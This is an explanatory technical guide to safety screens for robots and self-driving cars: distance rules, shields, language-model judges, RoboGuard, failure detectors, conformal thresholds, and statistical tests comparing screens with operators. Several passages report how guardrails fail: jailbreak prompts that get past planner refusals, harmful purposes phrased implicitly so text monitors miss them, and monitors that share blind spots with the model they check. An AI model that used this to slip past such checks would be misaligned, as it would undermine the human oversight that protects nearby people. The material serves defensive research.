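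They also ran the last controller on a real UR10e arm with a camera tracking a person live. At times *h* became negative. Often the arm was already backing away when this happened, but sometimes it was still moving towards the person, because the person had sped up faster than the software estimated and the arm couldn't reverse at once. Parma and colleagues suggest addressing this with a larger minimum distance, though that would cause more false blocks. They still conclude that the method "mathematically guarantees safety". The guarantee assumes that the person's acceleration stays constant during the predicted stop and that the arm can always accelerate as required, and the hardware test didn't meet those conditions.

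### Following distance for self-driving cars

Cars also need a distance that allows for stopping, but in traffic the vehicle ahead is usually moving as well. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules that researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017, includes a minimum following distance. It covers a bad case in which the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can, while the car behind keeps accelerating until it responds and then brakes only moderately. The minimum distance is:

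*vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)² ÷ 2*b* − *u*² ÷ 2*c*

Here *v* is the rear car's speed, *t* its response time, *a* its acceleration during that time and *b* its braking rate. The front car's speed is *u* and its braking rate is *c*. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the front car's braking distance.

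Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the rear car could accelerate at 2 m/s² and brake at 4, and the front car could brake at 8 (invented figures). With a response time of 0.5 seconds, the minimum distance is:

10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 m

With a response time of 2 seconds, it is:

40 + 4 + 72 − 25 = 91 m

The extra 1.5 seconds more than doubles the distance. At 20 m/s, a car covers a 40.4 m gap in about 2 seconds and a 91 m gap in about 4.5. A car that had to wait even 2 seconds for a remote agent to approve braking would need far more space than it has in busy traffic, so the decision to brake has to be made in the car.

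A screen can apply the formula to each proposed manoeuvre. If a lane change would leave less than the minimum distance to the car ahead, the screen blocks it. If another driver cuts in and shortens the gap, the rule requires the car to brake until the distance is safe again. Other RSS rules cover distances to the side, right of way and places where the car's view is blocked.

The guarantee depends heavily on the chosen braking rates. If worn brakes limit the rear car to 3 m/s², the first distance rises from 40.4 to about 59 m. If the front car hits a stationary lorry and stops almost instantly, the 25 m that the formula subtracts for its braking distance no longer applies, and the rear car needs about 65 m. Assuming the worst for every value would leave gaps so long that other drivers would keep moving into them, causing the car to brake repeatedly.

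A car that follows every RSS rule shouldn't be to blame for a crash, but another driver can still run into it. The rules also don't correct errors in what the car perceives. In Uber's test car in Tempe, a distance rule would have been applied to the wrong distance, because the car never correctly predicted Elaine Herzberg's path.

### Shields for learned controllers

Some dangers depend on the order of actions rather than on a single distance or temperature. A screen that enforces rules about order is called a shield, and engineers often place one around a controller that has learned its behaviour by trial and error. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a paper on cloud software, describes shields as monitoring or correcting unsafe actions according to rules in temporal logic, a notation for requirements about time and order. For example, a rule might say that a feed valve must stay closed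 until a purge has finished.

To build a shield, the engineer makes a simplified model of the machine and works out every state from which the machine can stay safe, whatever its surroundings do. While the machine runs, the shield blocks any action that would take the machine out of those states, or substitutes a permitted one.

Suppose a learned controller fills a 100-litre tank through a valve that adds up to 10 litres a second and, once open, must stay open for three seconds (the figures are invented). If the valve opens at 85 litres, the tank won't overflow in the first second but could in the next. The shield therefore blocks the controller from opening the valve above 70 litres, since 70 + (3 × 10) = 100. A screen that checked only one second ahead would let the valve open at up to 90 litres, and the valve might then not close in time to prevent an overflow.

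The guarantee depends on the model being accurate. If a worn valve lets through 12 litres a second, the tank could overflow from 70 litres even though the shield applies its rule correctly. Models also grow quickly with each added quantity. A machine with ten quantities, each rounded to ten levels, has 10 billion possible states, so engineers have to leave out some quantities or use coarser levels. Each simplification has to err towards blocking actions.

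Engineers can also train a neural network to learn a safety function like *h*, rather than finding one by hand. But *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) points out that a learned function guarantees nothing until someone has verified that it meets the required conditions. Verification tools can translate the network and the machine's behaviour into a logical formula for a solver, or search the possible states for a violation. Passing ordinary tests isn't enough, because the function could still be wrong in a state the tests never reached.

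### Hazards that the rules leave out

A rule detects only the hazard it describes. A robot that keeps the correct distance from a technician may be carrying an open container of acid, and a car at a safe distance from a school bus may be about to pass it illegally. Huang and colleagues note that distance sensors can't tell a trained operator from an intruder, or ordinary work from a dangerous action.

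The same limitation causes false blocks. A separation rule usually treats anything approaching the robot as a person, so a delivery cart can stop the arm. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* (Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues, 2021) extends the distance formula to include the kind of object approaching. This could recover lost time, but it adds a way to make a false pass, because the robot may keep only the shorter distance allowed for carts if the sensor mistakes a person for one.

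A robot can harm people without touching them. In *A Survey of Methods for Safe Human-Robot Interaction*, Lasota, Fong and Shah (2017) give the hypothetical example of a robot that works near people with a sharp cutting tool and always stops in time. It injures nobody but can still cause stress, which they count as a harm in its own right. In the experiment by Pereira and colleagues, participants whose robot stopped at a fixed distance felt safer after 12 trials than those whose robot kept working near them, although both methods were designed to stop the robot before a person could touch it.

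Operators' reasons for refusing proposals can show which hazards the rules leave out. Suppose operators record 40 justified refusals in six months, and the proposed rules would have blocked 28 of those actions (invented figures). The engineer can examine the other 12 one by one. If four involved a load too heavy for the gripper, a weight sensor and a new limit would cover them. If the other eight depended on recognising what a container held or what a colleague was about to do, the company would have to keep a person for those cases or add a screen that can judge context.

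## Building a screen from learned models

A robot arm that carries a pan of hot oil over a child can obey its speed limit, keep the required distance and still scald the child if the pan slips. An engineer could write a rule about hot pans and children, but would then need more rules for knives, open acid and heavy boxes. Each rule would also need software to detect the conditions it covers, such as that the object is a pan, that it is hot and that the person below is a child. Models trained on large collections of text and images can do some of this.

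The learned controllers that move robots offer little protection by themselves. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction, and produces the robot's movements. In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested four VLAs on pairs of safe and dangerous tasks that need almost the same movement, such as inserting an object into a harmless slot or into a power socket. They trained each VLA only on the safe tasks. On a physical arm, one VLA completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the dangerous ones, with 100 trials for each instruction. When handing an object to a soft mannequin that stood in for a baby, it completed 89% of the safe handovers and 82% of the dangerous ones.

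### Judging a plan against written rules

The most direct kind of learned screen is a language model that takes written rules, a description or picture of the scene and the proposed action, and outputs whether the action breaks a rule. Google DeepMind used one on a fleet of office robots, running more than 20 at once. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) describes how a language model proposed tasks based on what was in a robot's view, and a language model given a separate prompt checked each task against the rules and the robot's abilities.

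In a sample of 64 scenes, the proposer suggested 259 tasks, and the researchers judged 31 of them unsafe or impossible. The automated check rejected 17 of the 31, a catch rate of 55%, and the robots' remote operators refused the other 14. The check also rejected 28 of the 228 acceptable tasks, or 12%. With only 31 unsuitable tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 36% to 73%. Some of those tasks were impossible but not unsafe, so the catch rate for unsafe tasks alone could be higher or lower.

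Written rules made a large difference in a harder test. Ahn and colleagues set up five scenes with people, sharp objects and lifelike toy animals, then prompted the proposer to suggest unsafe tasks. The check caught 4 of 36 unsafe tasks without the rules and 34 with them.

The ASIMOV benchmark, described in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), is a larger test of the same ability. It was built partly from robots' camera images, edited to add hazards, and partly from US hospital records of injuries. Its validation set has 2,273 actions, and people labelled 1,140 of them as desirable or not. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the human labels 83.6% of the time with no written rules and 85.1% when given Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics.

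The rule set with the best overall results raised agreement to 87.7%, but it was about 300,000 characters long, which slows every check. It helped most when the researchers told the model to treat good as bad. Agreement was then 80.9% with the long rules and 33.6% with no rules.

Agreement combines false passes and false blocks, so it does not measure the share of unsafe actions the model catches. In a live demonstration, the model wrongly blocked cutting a banana because one of its rules protected fragile items.

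Newer models may do better than the older ones used in these tests, but a good score on written questions doesn't guarantee a good score on pictures. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), which introduced a second version of the benchmark, found that the leading models of September 2025 tended to score lower on images, video and actions than on text. In one of its tests, the model is told that each robot arm can lift 10 kg and must point to the objects within that limit. According to *ARC* (2026), every major model tested on such limits, including GPT-5, violated them at least 30% of the time. A load sensor and a fixed rule would be a better screen for weight limits.

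Chen and colleagues also tested a vision-language model, which processes images and text, as a way to screen a robot controller's actions against the scene in simulation. The model either allowed the controller's actions or made the robot hold still. Its results varied widely between hazards.

| Hazard | Unsafe tasks caught | Safe tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical | 100% | 5% |
| Fire | 100% | 33% |
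| Privacy | 100% | 0% |
| Personal injury | 93% | 22% |
| Food | 75% | 0% |
| Chemical | 73% | 13% |
| Damage or loss of property | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 77% | 10% |

A company that looked only at the average would not know that this judge missed every property hazard. False blocks also cause delays. In a robot cell with 600 proposals a day, nearly all safe, a 22% false-block rate would stop about 132 safe actions. If the screen sent each one to a technician for a 20-second review, the arm would lose 44 minutes a day.

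Adding images made the same judge block fewer safe tasks but also catch fewer unsafe ones. With text alone, it caught 91.6% of unsafe tasks and blocked 25.0% of safe ones. With text and images, it caught 83.3% and blocked 13.8%. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) reports a similar effect for a screen called EMBGuard. Adding the robot's camera image cut its false alarm rate on plans from 26.8% to 18.1%, possibly because the image diluted the signs of danger in the text.

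A screen that reads only the request can miss a harmful purpose. Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, tested three widely used text screens on requests for ordinary kitchen tasks with harmful purposes, such as putting cream cheese in a bowl to make a dog sick. The screens flagged 92–98% of the 51 requests that stated the harm outright, but only 0–6% of the versions that implied it. Human annotators recognised 82% of the implied versions, although they also flagged 10% of harmless requests. When the researchers adjusted the thresholds so that the screens flagged 10% of harmless robot instructions, most of the screens still missed about half of the implied requests.

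### Turning rules into formal constraints

A language model can also write constraints for conventional software to enforce. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called RoboGuard that does this. An engineer gives RoboGuard general rules, such as not harming people and avoiding hazardous areas. The robot builds a map of regions and objects as it moves, and the language model uses this map to turn each rule into constraints in temporal logic, the notation that shields use. If a person is standing in a narrow passage, for example, a constraint might forbid the robot from entering the passage.

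The conventional software then checks the proposed plan action by action. If the plan satisfies every constraint, it passes unchanged. Otherwise, RoboGuard replaces it with one that does.

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard on seven harmful behaviours, such as blocking an emergency exit, with ten phrasings of each in three kinds of simulated environment. They used prompts designed to get past the planner's own refusals. The planner produced unsafe plans in 92.3% of attempts without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. When the attacker could see RoboGuard's internal state, the rate rose to 5.2%. On a physical wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped all 35 harmful requests.

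All ten safe tasks in each setting went ahead, but ten tasks are too few to establish a low false-block rate. A screen that wrongly blocked a quarter of safe tasks would let all ten through about 6% of the time. The harmful requests were also deliberate attacks, whereas a factory's planner would more often make mistakes, which may be easier or harder to catch.

RoboGuard comes with a proof that the final plan obeys the constraints, but not that the language model wrote the right ones. The failures in the tests came from missing or unsuitable constraints. In some scenes, the model had to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon as well as a tool. RoboGuard also depends on the robot's map, so it writes no constraint to protect a person the robot hasn't yet detected. In the office-building tests, removing the model's step-by-step reasoning raised the rate of unsafe plans from 4.3% to 12.8%.

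Huang and colleagues used a language model only while designing their system, so an engineer could review and correct the model's distance rule before anyone relied on it. RoboGuard can adapt its constraints to a new scene, but nobody has time to review them before the robot moves.

### Detecting that a robot is about to fail

A learned controller can go wrong while carrying out a plan that a judge correctly approved. The gripper may close beside an object instead of around it, or the arm may repeat a useless movement. A failure detector looks for early signs of such errors so that the robot can stop, back up or ask for help.

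*SAFE* (2025) trains a detector on successful and failed runs and tests it on tasks outside that training. The detector reads a VLA's internal features, the numbers the VLA calculates when turning an image into movement, and converts them into one score for the likelihood of failure. *FailureSpot* (2026) produces a score at every moment, so an engineer can compare when the alarm sounded with when the failure began. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two scores, raises an alarm if either crosses its threshold, and tests this method on two VLAs and six real-world tasks. Using two scores can catch more failures, but if each raises a false alarm in 5% of good runs (an invented figure), together they could do so in up to 10%.

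The robot also has to choose a fallback after the alarm, and a dropped bottle needs a different response from a trapped arm. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tested how well a detector could identify the type of failure at its first alarm. On a physical robot, its versions were right 54–57% of the time for familiar tasks but only 13–22% for new ones, where random guessing would be right 20% of the time. For an unfamiliar task, the engineer should therefore choose a fallback that is safe for every likely type of failure.

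A failure detector can't replace a hazard check, because it only predicts whether the robot will complete its task. If a robot smoothly hands a knife to a baby, the task has succeeded and there is no failure to detect.

A learned screen can also estimate danger directly. In *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics*, Chen and Nan (2026) trained a model on examples of collisions and near misses to estimate the risk of each action before a robot carries it out. Their system accepts low-risk actions, slightly corrects moderate-risk ones and switches to a recovery movement when a collision is likely. It reduced collisions in all three test tasks, which included reaching around an obstacle.

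### Asking for help when several actions are plausible

All these models produce scores, and an engineer has to decide how high a score must be to act on. Conformal prediction sets that threshold from past cases with known answers. KnowNo, the method in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), applies it to a language model that plans for a robot. The model proposes several actions and gives each a probability, and conformal prediction keeps those that meet the threshold. The robot carries out the action if only one remains and asks a person if more than one does.

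Suppose a technician has marked the correct action in 99 past cases, and the engineer wants the robot to leave the correct action out of its plausible set no more than 10% of the time. For each case, the score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct action. A high score means the model nearly overlooked it. The engineer sorts the scores from smallest to largest and finds the position of the threshold:

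(99 + 1) × (1 − 0.10) = 90

The threshold is therefore the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.75 (an invented value), the robot keeps every action whose probability is at least 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. The table shows two invented cases in which the robot has to put a bottle away.

| Possible action | Labelled bottle | Unlabelled bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Put it in the solvent cabinet | 0.84 | 0.55 |
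| Put it in the waste bin | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| Leave it on the bench | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Only the solvent cabinet reaches the 0.25 threshold for the labelled bottle, so the robot acts. The cabinet and the bin both reach it for the unlabelled bottle, so the robot asks for help. The robot should also ask if no action reaches the threshold.

The 90th score works as the threshold because a new case that resembles the other 99 is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th when added to them. In 90 of those 100 positions, its score is no higher than the threshold, so the correct action stays in the set. The robot acts wrongly on its own only when the set contains a single action and that action is wrong, which should happen in at most 10% of cases.

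A stricter limit requires more cases. With 99 cases, a 1% limit sets the threshold at the 99th score, which is the largest. A limit of 1 in 150, which the robot cell needed in an earlier example, requires at least 149 cases. With fewer, no threshold meets the limit and the robot has to ask every time. Stricter limits also keep more actions in the set, so the robot asks more often and waits longer.

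The guarantee is an average over similar cases. Suppose 90% of the robot's cases are routine, and the correct action stays in the set in 98% of them. In the other 10%, someone is standing nearby, and the correct action stays in the set only 18% of the time. The average is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 18% = 90%, which meets the limit even though the robot is unreliable whenever a person is close. The engineer could set a separate threshold for cases with people nearby, but would need enough examples of those cases.

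The true rate at which the correct action stays in also depends on which 99 cases the engineer collected, and will usually be between 83% and 95%. If the factory introduces a new type of container, the old cases no longer represent the new ones and the guarantee doesn't apply.

For failure detectors, the same method can instead limit false alarms. *FailureSpot* sets its threshold from successful runs of familiar tasks, which limits how often a good run causes a false alarm but not how many failures the detector misses. The false-alarm limit is not guaranteed on unfamiliar tasks. Recalculating a threshold takes 0.1 to 1.3 milliseconds in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, but collecting new cases and checking their answers takes much longer.

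Some robots could recover from a doubtful situation without a person's help. As part of its safety test, *EmbodiSafety* (2026) assesses whether a model chooses correctly between recovering by itself and handing over to a human.

### When the screen and the proposer share a blind spot

A learned screen may miss the same hazards as the model it checks, especially if both were trained on similar data. The office robots offer some evidence of this. Their check caught 94% of unsafe tasks when Ahn and colleagues prompted the proposer to be unsafe, and 85% when the proposer had no safety rules. The catch rate fell to 67% when the proposer followed the same written rules as the check.

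This is probably because a proposer with good rules already avoids the obvious dangers, leaving the ones that the rules and the models handle badly. The last group had only 15 unsafe tasks, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Still, engineers should measure a screen's catch rate on mistakes that their own proposer makes, because testing it on a collection of obvious hazards will probably make it look better than it is.

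Adding more models to a screen may not help much. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026), which studied chat models rather than robots, compared seven automated monitors in pairs. In 15 of the 21 pairs, both monitors missed the same harmful requests more often than independent failures would predict. At the same false-alarm rate, all seven together missed more harmful requests than the best one alone.

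RoboGuard has a similar weakness, because its planner and its constraint generator both used GPT-4o in the tests. Ravichandran and colleagues keep the user's request away from the model that writes the constraints, so a hostile request can't directly influence them. But if GPT-4o hasn't learned that a particular cleaning fluid is dangerous near a heater, the planner may propose putting it there and the constraints may fail to forbid it.

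A screen that reads the proposer's internal features depends on what information the proposer has retained from its training. Karne and Balaji trained a simple classifier to recognise harmful requests from these features. It worked almost perfectly on the vision-language model from which one robot controller was built, but flagged only 12–16% of harmful requests on the controller itself. Robot training may have removed the information or changed it into a form that a simple classifier can't detect.

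Retraining can remove some blind spots. Karne retrained one monitor on requests worded indirectly, plainly and bluntly, and its catch rate on harmful requests that the chat model would have answered rose from 24% to 89%. Chen and colleagues retrained the robot controller, adding examples in which it refused dangerous tasks. On the physical arm, the share of dangerous tasks it completed fell from 39.6% to 0.4%, with no loss of success on safe ones. The retrained controller never threw away valuables in 100 trials, although the vision-language judge had missed every property hazard in simulation. Most of the retrained controllers' remaining errors in simulation involved pairs of tasks that look alike, such as handing different objects to a baby. A retrained controller and a separate judge might therefore each catch some hazards that the other misses.

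A different sensor can reveal faults that two camera-based models would share. *ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the movement in the camera image with the movement implied by the arm's joint sensors and recent commands. A frozen or delayed image won't match the joint readings, and the robot stops safely if it can't recover. The method raised task success by 9.8 percentage points when images arrived late and by 7.0 points when the arm's actions drifted. Although it can detect an outdated image, it can't recognise a child in a current one.

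Fixed rules should stay in place beneath the learned screen. Ahn and colleagues kept conventional robot safety controls because prompting a language model can't guarantee that it follows its instructions. Sermanet and colleagues propose, but did not build, a physically separate "safety brain" that checks every instruction before it reaches the robot's body. An interlock or distance limit can't detect that a pan is hot, but it will still slow or stop the arm when the learned models are wrong. For hazards that no fixed rule covers, the learned screen may be the only check, and even a small overlap between its faults and the proposer's can use up all the misses it is allowed, as the earlier calculation showed.

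### How quickly the screen has to answer

A judge that reasons carefully may answer too late to prevent an accident. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes this as a trade-off between reaction speed and depth of reasoning. One of the faster detectors it covers signals an unusual situation in under 100 milliseconds, in which time a person walking at 1.6 m/s moves less than 16 cm. If a vision-language judge took 2 seconds (an invented figure), the person could reach a robot arm before it answered.

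RoboGuard calls a language model once per check, using about 4,300 tokens (pieces of text), which can add a lot of time. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* compared the delays of several screens on safe tasks, using a ratio in which higher means slower. The ratio was 15.05 for RoboGuard, 20.40 for RoboSafe and 4.70 for MADRA.

Whether a slow screen is acceptable depends on the decision. The times in the next table are illustrative.

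| Decision | Time available | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Stop an arm as a person walks towards it | Tenths of a second | Distance rule |
| Brake for a car that cuts in | Tenths of a second | Rule in the car |
| Stop an arm that is losing its grip | Under a second | Failure detector |
| Approve an arm's path before it starts | A few seconds | Learned judge or formal constraints |
| Raise a reactor's temperature by 2 °C | Several minutes | Fixed limits, then a learned judge or an operator |

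A verdict also becomes less reliable as the scene changes. Chen and colleagues had their judge check the scene again about every 20 robot steps. Their physical arm moved at two steps a second, so that would be once every 10 seconds. A judge could correctly approve moving a hot pan over an empty floor, and a child could crawl under it before the next check. The engineer should give each verdict an expiry time and cancel it early if a faster sensor detects that someone has entered the area. The arm can then stop, holding the pan away from the child, until the judge has checked a new picture.

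## Testing the screen against the operator it replaces

Before a screen takes over approvals, it has to meet the machine's reliability target and protect people at least as well as the operator does now. The share of known hazards it catches is relevant only to the first requirement. To test the second, an engineer gives the operator and the screen the same proposed actions, then checks both sets of decisions against a third source of evidence.

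### Deciding what counts as unsafe

The engineer should write down what "unsafe" means before anyone sees a result. In the robot cell, it might mean any path that hits a fixed object or brings the arm within 50 cm of a person at more than 0.25 m/s (invented limits). Without a fixed definition, the people who built the screen can afterwards find a reason why each path it missed was acceptable.

A factory may have hundreds of thousands of past approvals readily available for testing a screen, but they are unreliable as correct answers. If a technician approved an unsafe path, the records usually don't distinguish it from any other approval. A screen that blocks the path is then scored as making a false block, and would score better by repeating the technician's mistake. Because every decision the technician made is counted as correct, no screen can score higher than the technician. Past refusals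 are no more reliable, because the refused action never happened and nobody saw whether it would have caused harm.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe how to judge a self-driving car's monitor, which either allows a planned movement or intervenes. A rule set in advance, which doesn't use the monitor's own score, determines the correct answer. If the monitor allowed the movement, later sensor records usually show whether the movement broke the rule. If it intervened, the records show only what happened afterwards, and a safe outcome after braking doesn't prove that the car needed to brake. The engineer then has to use data from before the intervention to reconstruct what would have happened without it. Salako and Muhammad caution that this reconstruction depends on the model used and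 may not settle the question.

In the robot cell, the third source could be a motion-tracking system that neither the planner nor the screen uses, together with two engineers who study each path without time pressure. If the engineers relied on the screen's own camera, a frozen image could mislead both them and the screen, and the screen's wrong answer would be scored as correct. When the two engineers disagree, a third should decide without seeing the operator's or the screen's answer. Some labels will still be wrong. An error rate of 2% on 400 proposals would mean eight wrong labels, which matters when the operator and the screen disagree on only a few dozen proposals.

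### Giving both the same proposals

Unsafe cases can come from past incidents, near misses and the site's hazard study. The engineer should sort them by the harm they could cause and include enough of the most serious ones to report their results separately, because a purely random sample would probably contain mostly minor cases.

The test should also include ordinary situations. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, cite a study in which over 90% of self-driving car crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. They propose a test, modelled partly on the human driving licence, that checks each skill, such as following another car, at several levels of risk.

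The test cases must be ones that the screen's developers did not use to build or adjust it. If they change the screen after seeing the results, they need new cases for the next test.

To test the operator, the engineer can mix the planted proposals described earlier with safe ones and present them at the normal pace, alongside the technician's other duties. If one proposal in 50 is unsafe, a test with 400 unsafe proposals needs 20,000 proposals in total. At 600 a day, that takes one technician about 33 working days, or four technicians a little over eight days each. As in any planted test, the technicians will probably be more alert than usual. This error is safer than the reverse because it raises the standard the screen must meet.

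The screen should run on the computer, sensors and network it will have in the cell, including their usual delays and dropouts. The screen and the technician should each have the information they would have in service, even if it differs. The technician may be able to see the arm through a window, for example. If the screen escalates a proposal, an operator should answer it, and the engineer should score the final decision.

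### A comparison of 400 unsafe proposals

The table gives an invented result for the robot cell, with a screen that escalates nothing.

| | Screen stops it | Screen misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator stops it | 324 | 16 | 340 |
| Operator misses it | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Total | 372 | 28 | 400 |

The operator missed 15% of the unsafe proposals and the screen missed 7%. Because both judged the same proposals, the engineer can set aside the 336 where they agreed and compare them on the 64 where they differed. The screen was right in 48 of these and the operator in 16. If they were equally good, either would be equally likely to be right in each disagreement, and a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 tests. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in miss rates is about 4 to 12 percentage points.

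If the same data had been scored against the operator's past approvals, the 48 proposals that only the screen caught would have counted as false blocks, and the 12 that both the screen and the operator missed would have counted as correct decisions.

The technician and the screen both miss 12 of the 400 unsafe proposals, whereas they would both miss about 400 × 0.15 × 0.07 = 4.2 if they failed independently. Some of their misses probably have a shared cause, such as the camera that supplies both the technician's monitor and the screen. The technician misses 12 of the 28 unsafe proposals that the screen lets through, or 43%. Keeping the technician as a second check behind the screen would reduce the misses to 3%, rather than the 1% expected if their failures were independent.

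The company would also accept 16 failures that the operator would have prevented. Suppose 60 of the 400 proposals came up while someone was within reach of the arm, and all 16 failures were among those 60. The other 340 proposals could only have damaged parts or equipment.

| | Nobody within reach (340) | Someone within reach (60) |
|---|---|---|
| Operator misses | 60 | 0 |
| Screen misses | 12 | 16 |

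The operator now does better than the screen on proposals that could injure someone, missing none of them while the screen misses 27%. Even if the harm from all proposals is added together, the screen does worse if each of the 16 dangerous proposals it missed does more than three times as much harm as each of the 48 that only the screen caught, and a crushed hand is far more than three times as bad as a broken part.

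As with the planted-proposal test, the engineer should weight the results by how often each hazard really occurs. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) does this for cars by multiplying the probability of a crash in each situation by its consequences and by how often the situation arises, and adding up the results. Suppose that, of the 15 unsafe proposals a year assumed earlier for the cell, three come up when someone is within reach and 12 when nobody is. The operator would miss about 2.1 a year, and these could only damage equipment. The screen would miss about 1.2, but 0.8 of those could injure someone.

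The company could replace the technician's approval with the screen only when a door switch and a laser scanner confirm that nobody is within reach. It could also find out why the screen missed the 16, correct the fault and test again on new cases. A screen that misses 7% falls far short of the target of 1 in 150 worked out earlier for this cell, even if it beats the operator.

### How much a test without misses proves

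If a screen catches every unsafe proposal in a test, its true miss rate could still be above zero. Suppose it really misses 1%. The chance that it catches all of 300 independent cases is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A perfect score on 300 cases therefore supports the claim, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is no more than about 1%. The number of cases for any other limit is:

number of cases = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − miss rate)

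The number of cases needed is roughly 3 divided by the limit. A limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 cases, and the robot cell's limit of 1 in 150 requires about 450.

One miss raises the number of cases needed for the 1% claim from about 300 to about 470, and two raise it to about 630. The engineer has to choose the number of cases and allowed misses before starting, because adding cases after each miss until the total looks good enough would make it too easy for a poor screen to pass.

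A good screen can also fail a test like this. A screen with a 0.5% miss rate, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 cases without a miss. At a 0.1% miss rate, the chance is 74%. A larger test that allows a few misses would pass more of the good screens, but it costs more.

The formula assumes that the cases are independent and resemble those in service. Three thousand small variations on ten recorded incidents are not independent, because they mostly test the same ten hazards. The operator's perfect score in the table above is also uncertain, because it is based on only 60 cases.

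Salako and Muhammad show that a vague log of a monitor's errors can make an assessor too confident. Suppose a monitor makes one mistake after a long run of correct decisions. A cautious assessor who knows only that a mistake occurred can regain 95% confidence in the monitor after enough further correct decisions. An equally cautious assessor who knows the type of mistake may never regain that confidence if the earlier evidence did not rule out that a sufficiently accurate monitor almost never makes mistakes of that type. A screen's log should therefore record whether each error was a false pass or a false block.

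### Why driving more miles is not enough

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. They calculated how far the cars would have to drive to show that they match or beat the safety record of human drivers in the United States, where there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The table gives the miles needed for three claims, all with 95% confidence.

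| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', if the test has no such events | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The mileage in the last row also gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists. For a 5% improvement in the death rate, the distance rises to 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock assumed a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph. That fleet would take about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. Fleets are larger now, but 4,000 cars, roughly the size of Waymo's fleet, would still need about 13 years at that pace, and their software would change many times before then.

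Even a test that seems long enough may not reveal a dangerous car. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), the paper that introduced the RSS distance rules, considers a car that averages one accident per million hours. The car has about a 37% chance of completing a million hours of testing without an accident, and its record would then match that of a car that never has accidents.

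Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers need other evidence, such as simulation, scenario tests and pilot studies. They also pointed out that a test might need fewer miles if it only had to show that the car was at most slightly worse than a human driver. A company testing a screen this way would have to decide in advance how much worse than the operator it could be, and could reasonably allow a margin for damaged parts but none for injuries.

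Testing chosen scenarios has since become the dominant approach, according to *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies* (2026). Some researchers make dangerous events more common in the test and correct the result afterwards, a method called importance sampling. Others use earlier trials to choose each new one, so they need fewer trials.

Liu, Wang and colleagues use importance sampling in simulated traffic. In an example with invented numbers, another driver cuts in dangerously in one simulated trip out of 10,000. The engineer raises this to one trip in ten, 1,000 times as often, and counts each resulting crash as a thousandth of a crash. If 10,000 trips produce five of these crashes, the estimated rate is 5 × 0.001 ÷ 10,000, or one crash in 2 million trips. Without the adjustment, the engineer would need 2 million trips on average to see one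 crash. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the one-in-10,000 figure being right and the simulated drivers being realistic.

Another approach is to combine the test result with evidence engineers already have. Suppose they are 90% confident, from a screen's design and earlier checks, that it misses 0.1% of unsafe proposals, and it then catches all 300 in a test. If the only alternative is that the screen misses 2%, their confidence rises above 99.9%, because a screen that misses 2% would almost certainly have missed at least one. If the alternative is that it misses 0.2%, their confidence rises only to 92%, because a screen with that miss rate would also catch all 300 more than half the time.

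*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies a cautious version of this to self-driving cars, called conservative Bayesian inference, which uses the least favourable assumption that the earlier evidence allows. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) notes that a simple safety monitor may not need machine learning, so engineers can verify it by conventional methods and combine that evidence with road tests. The same applies to a screen built from a distance rule. But a researcher who helped develop conservative Bayesian inference acknowledged in a mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the final confidence depends heavily on how much confidence engineers could justify at the start.

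### Shadow mode, simulation, fault injection and staged trials

An engineer can test a screen on the machine, in a model of the machine, or with deliberate faults. No single method covers everything the company needs to know.

| Method | What the engineer can learn | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | False blocks, escalations and delay in real work | What would have followed a different decision |
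| Simulation | The outcome of either decision, even a dangerous one | The effect of anything the model leaves out |
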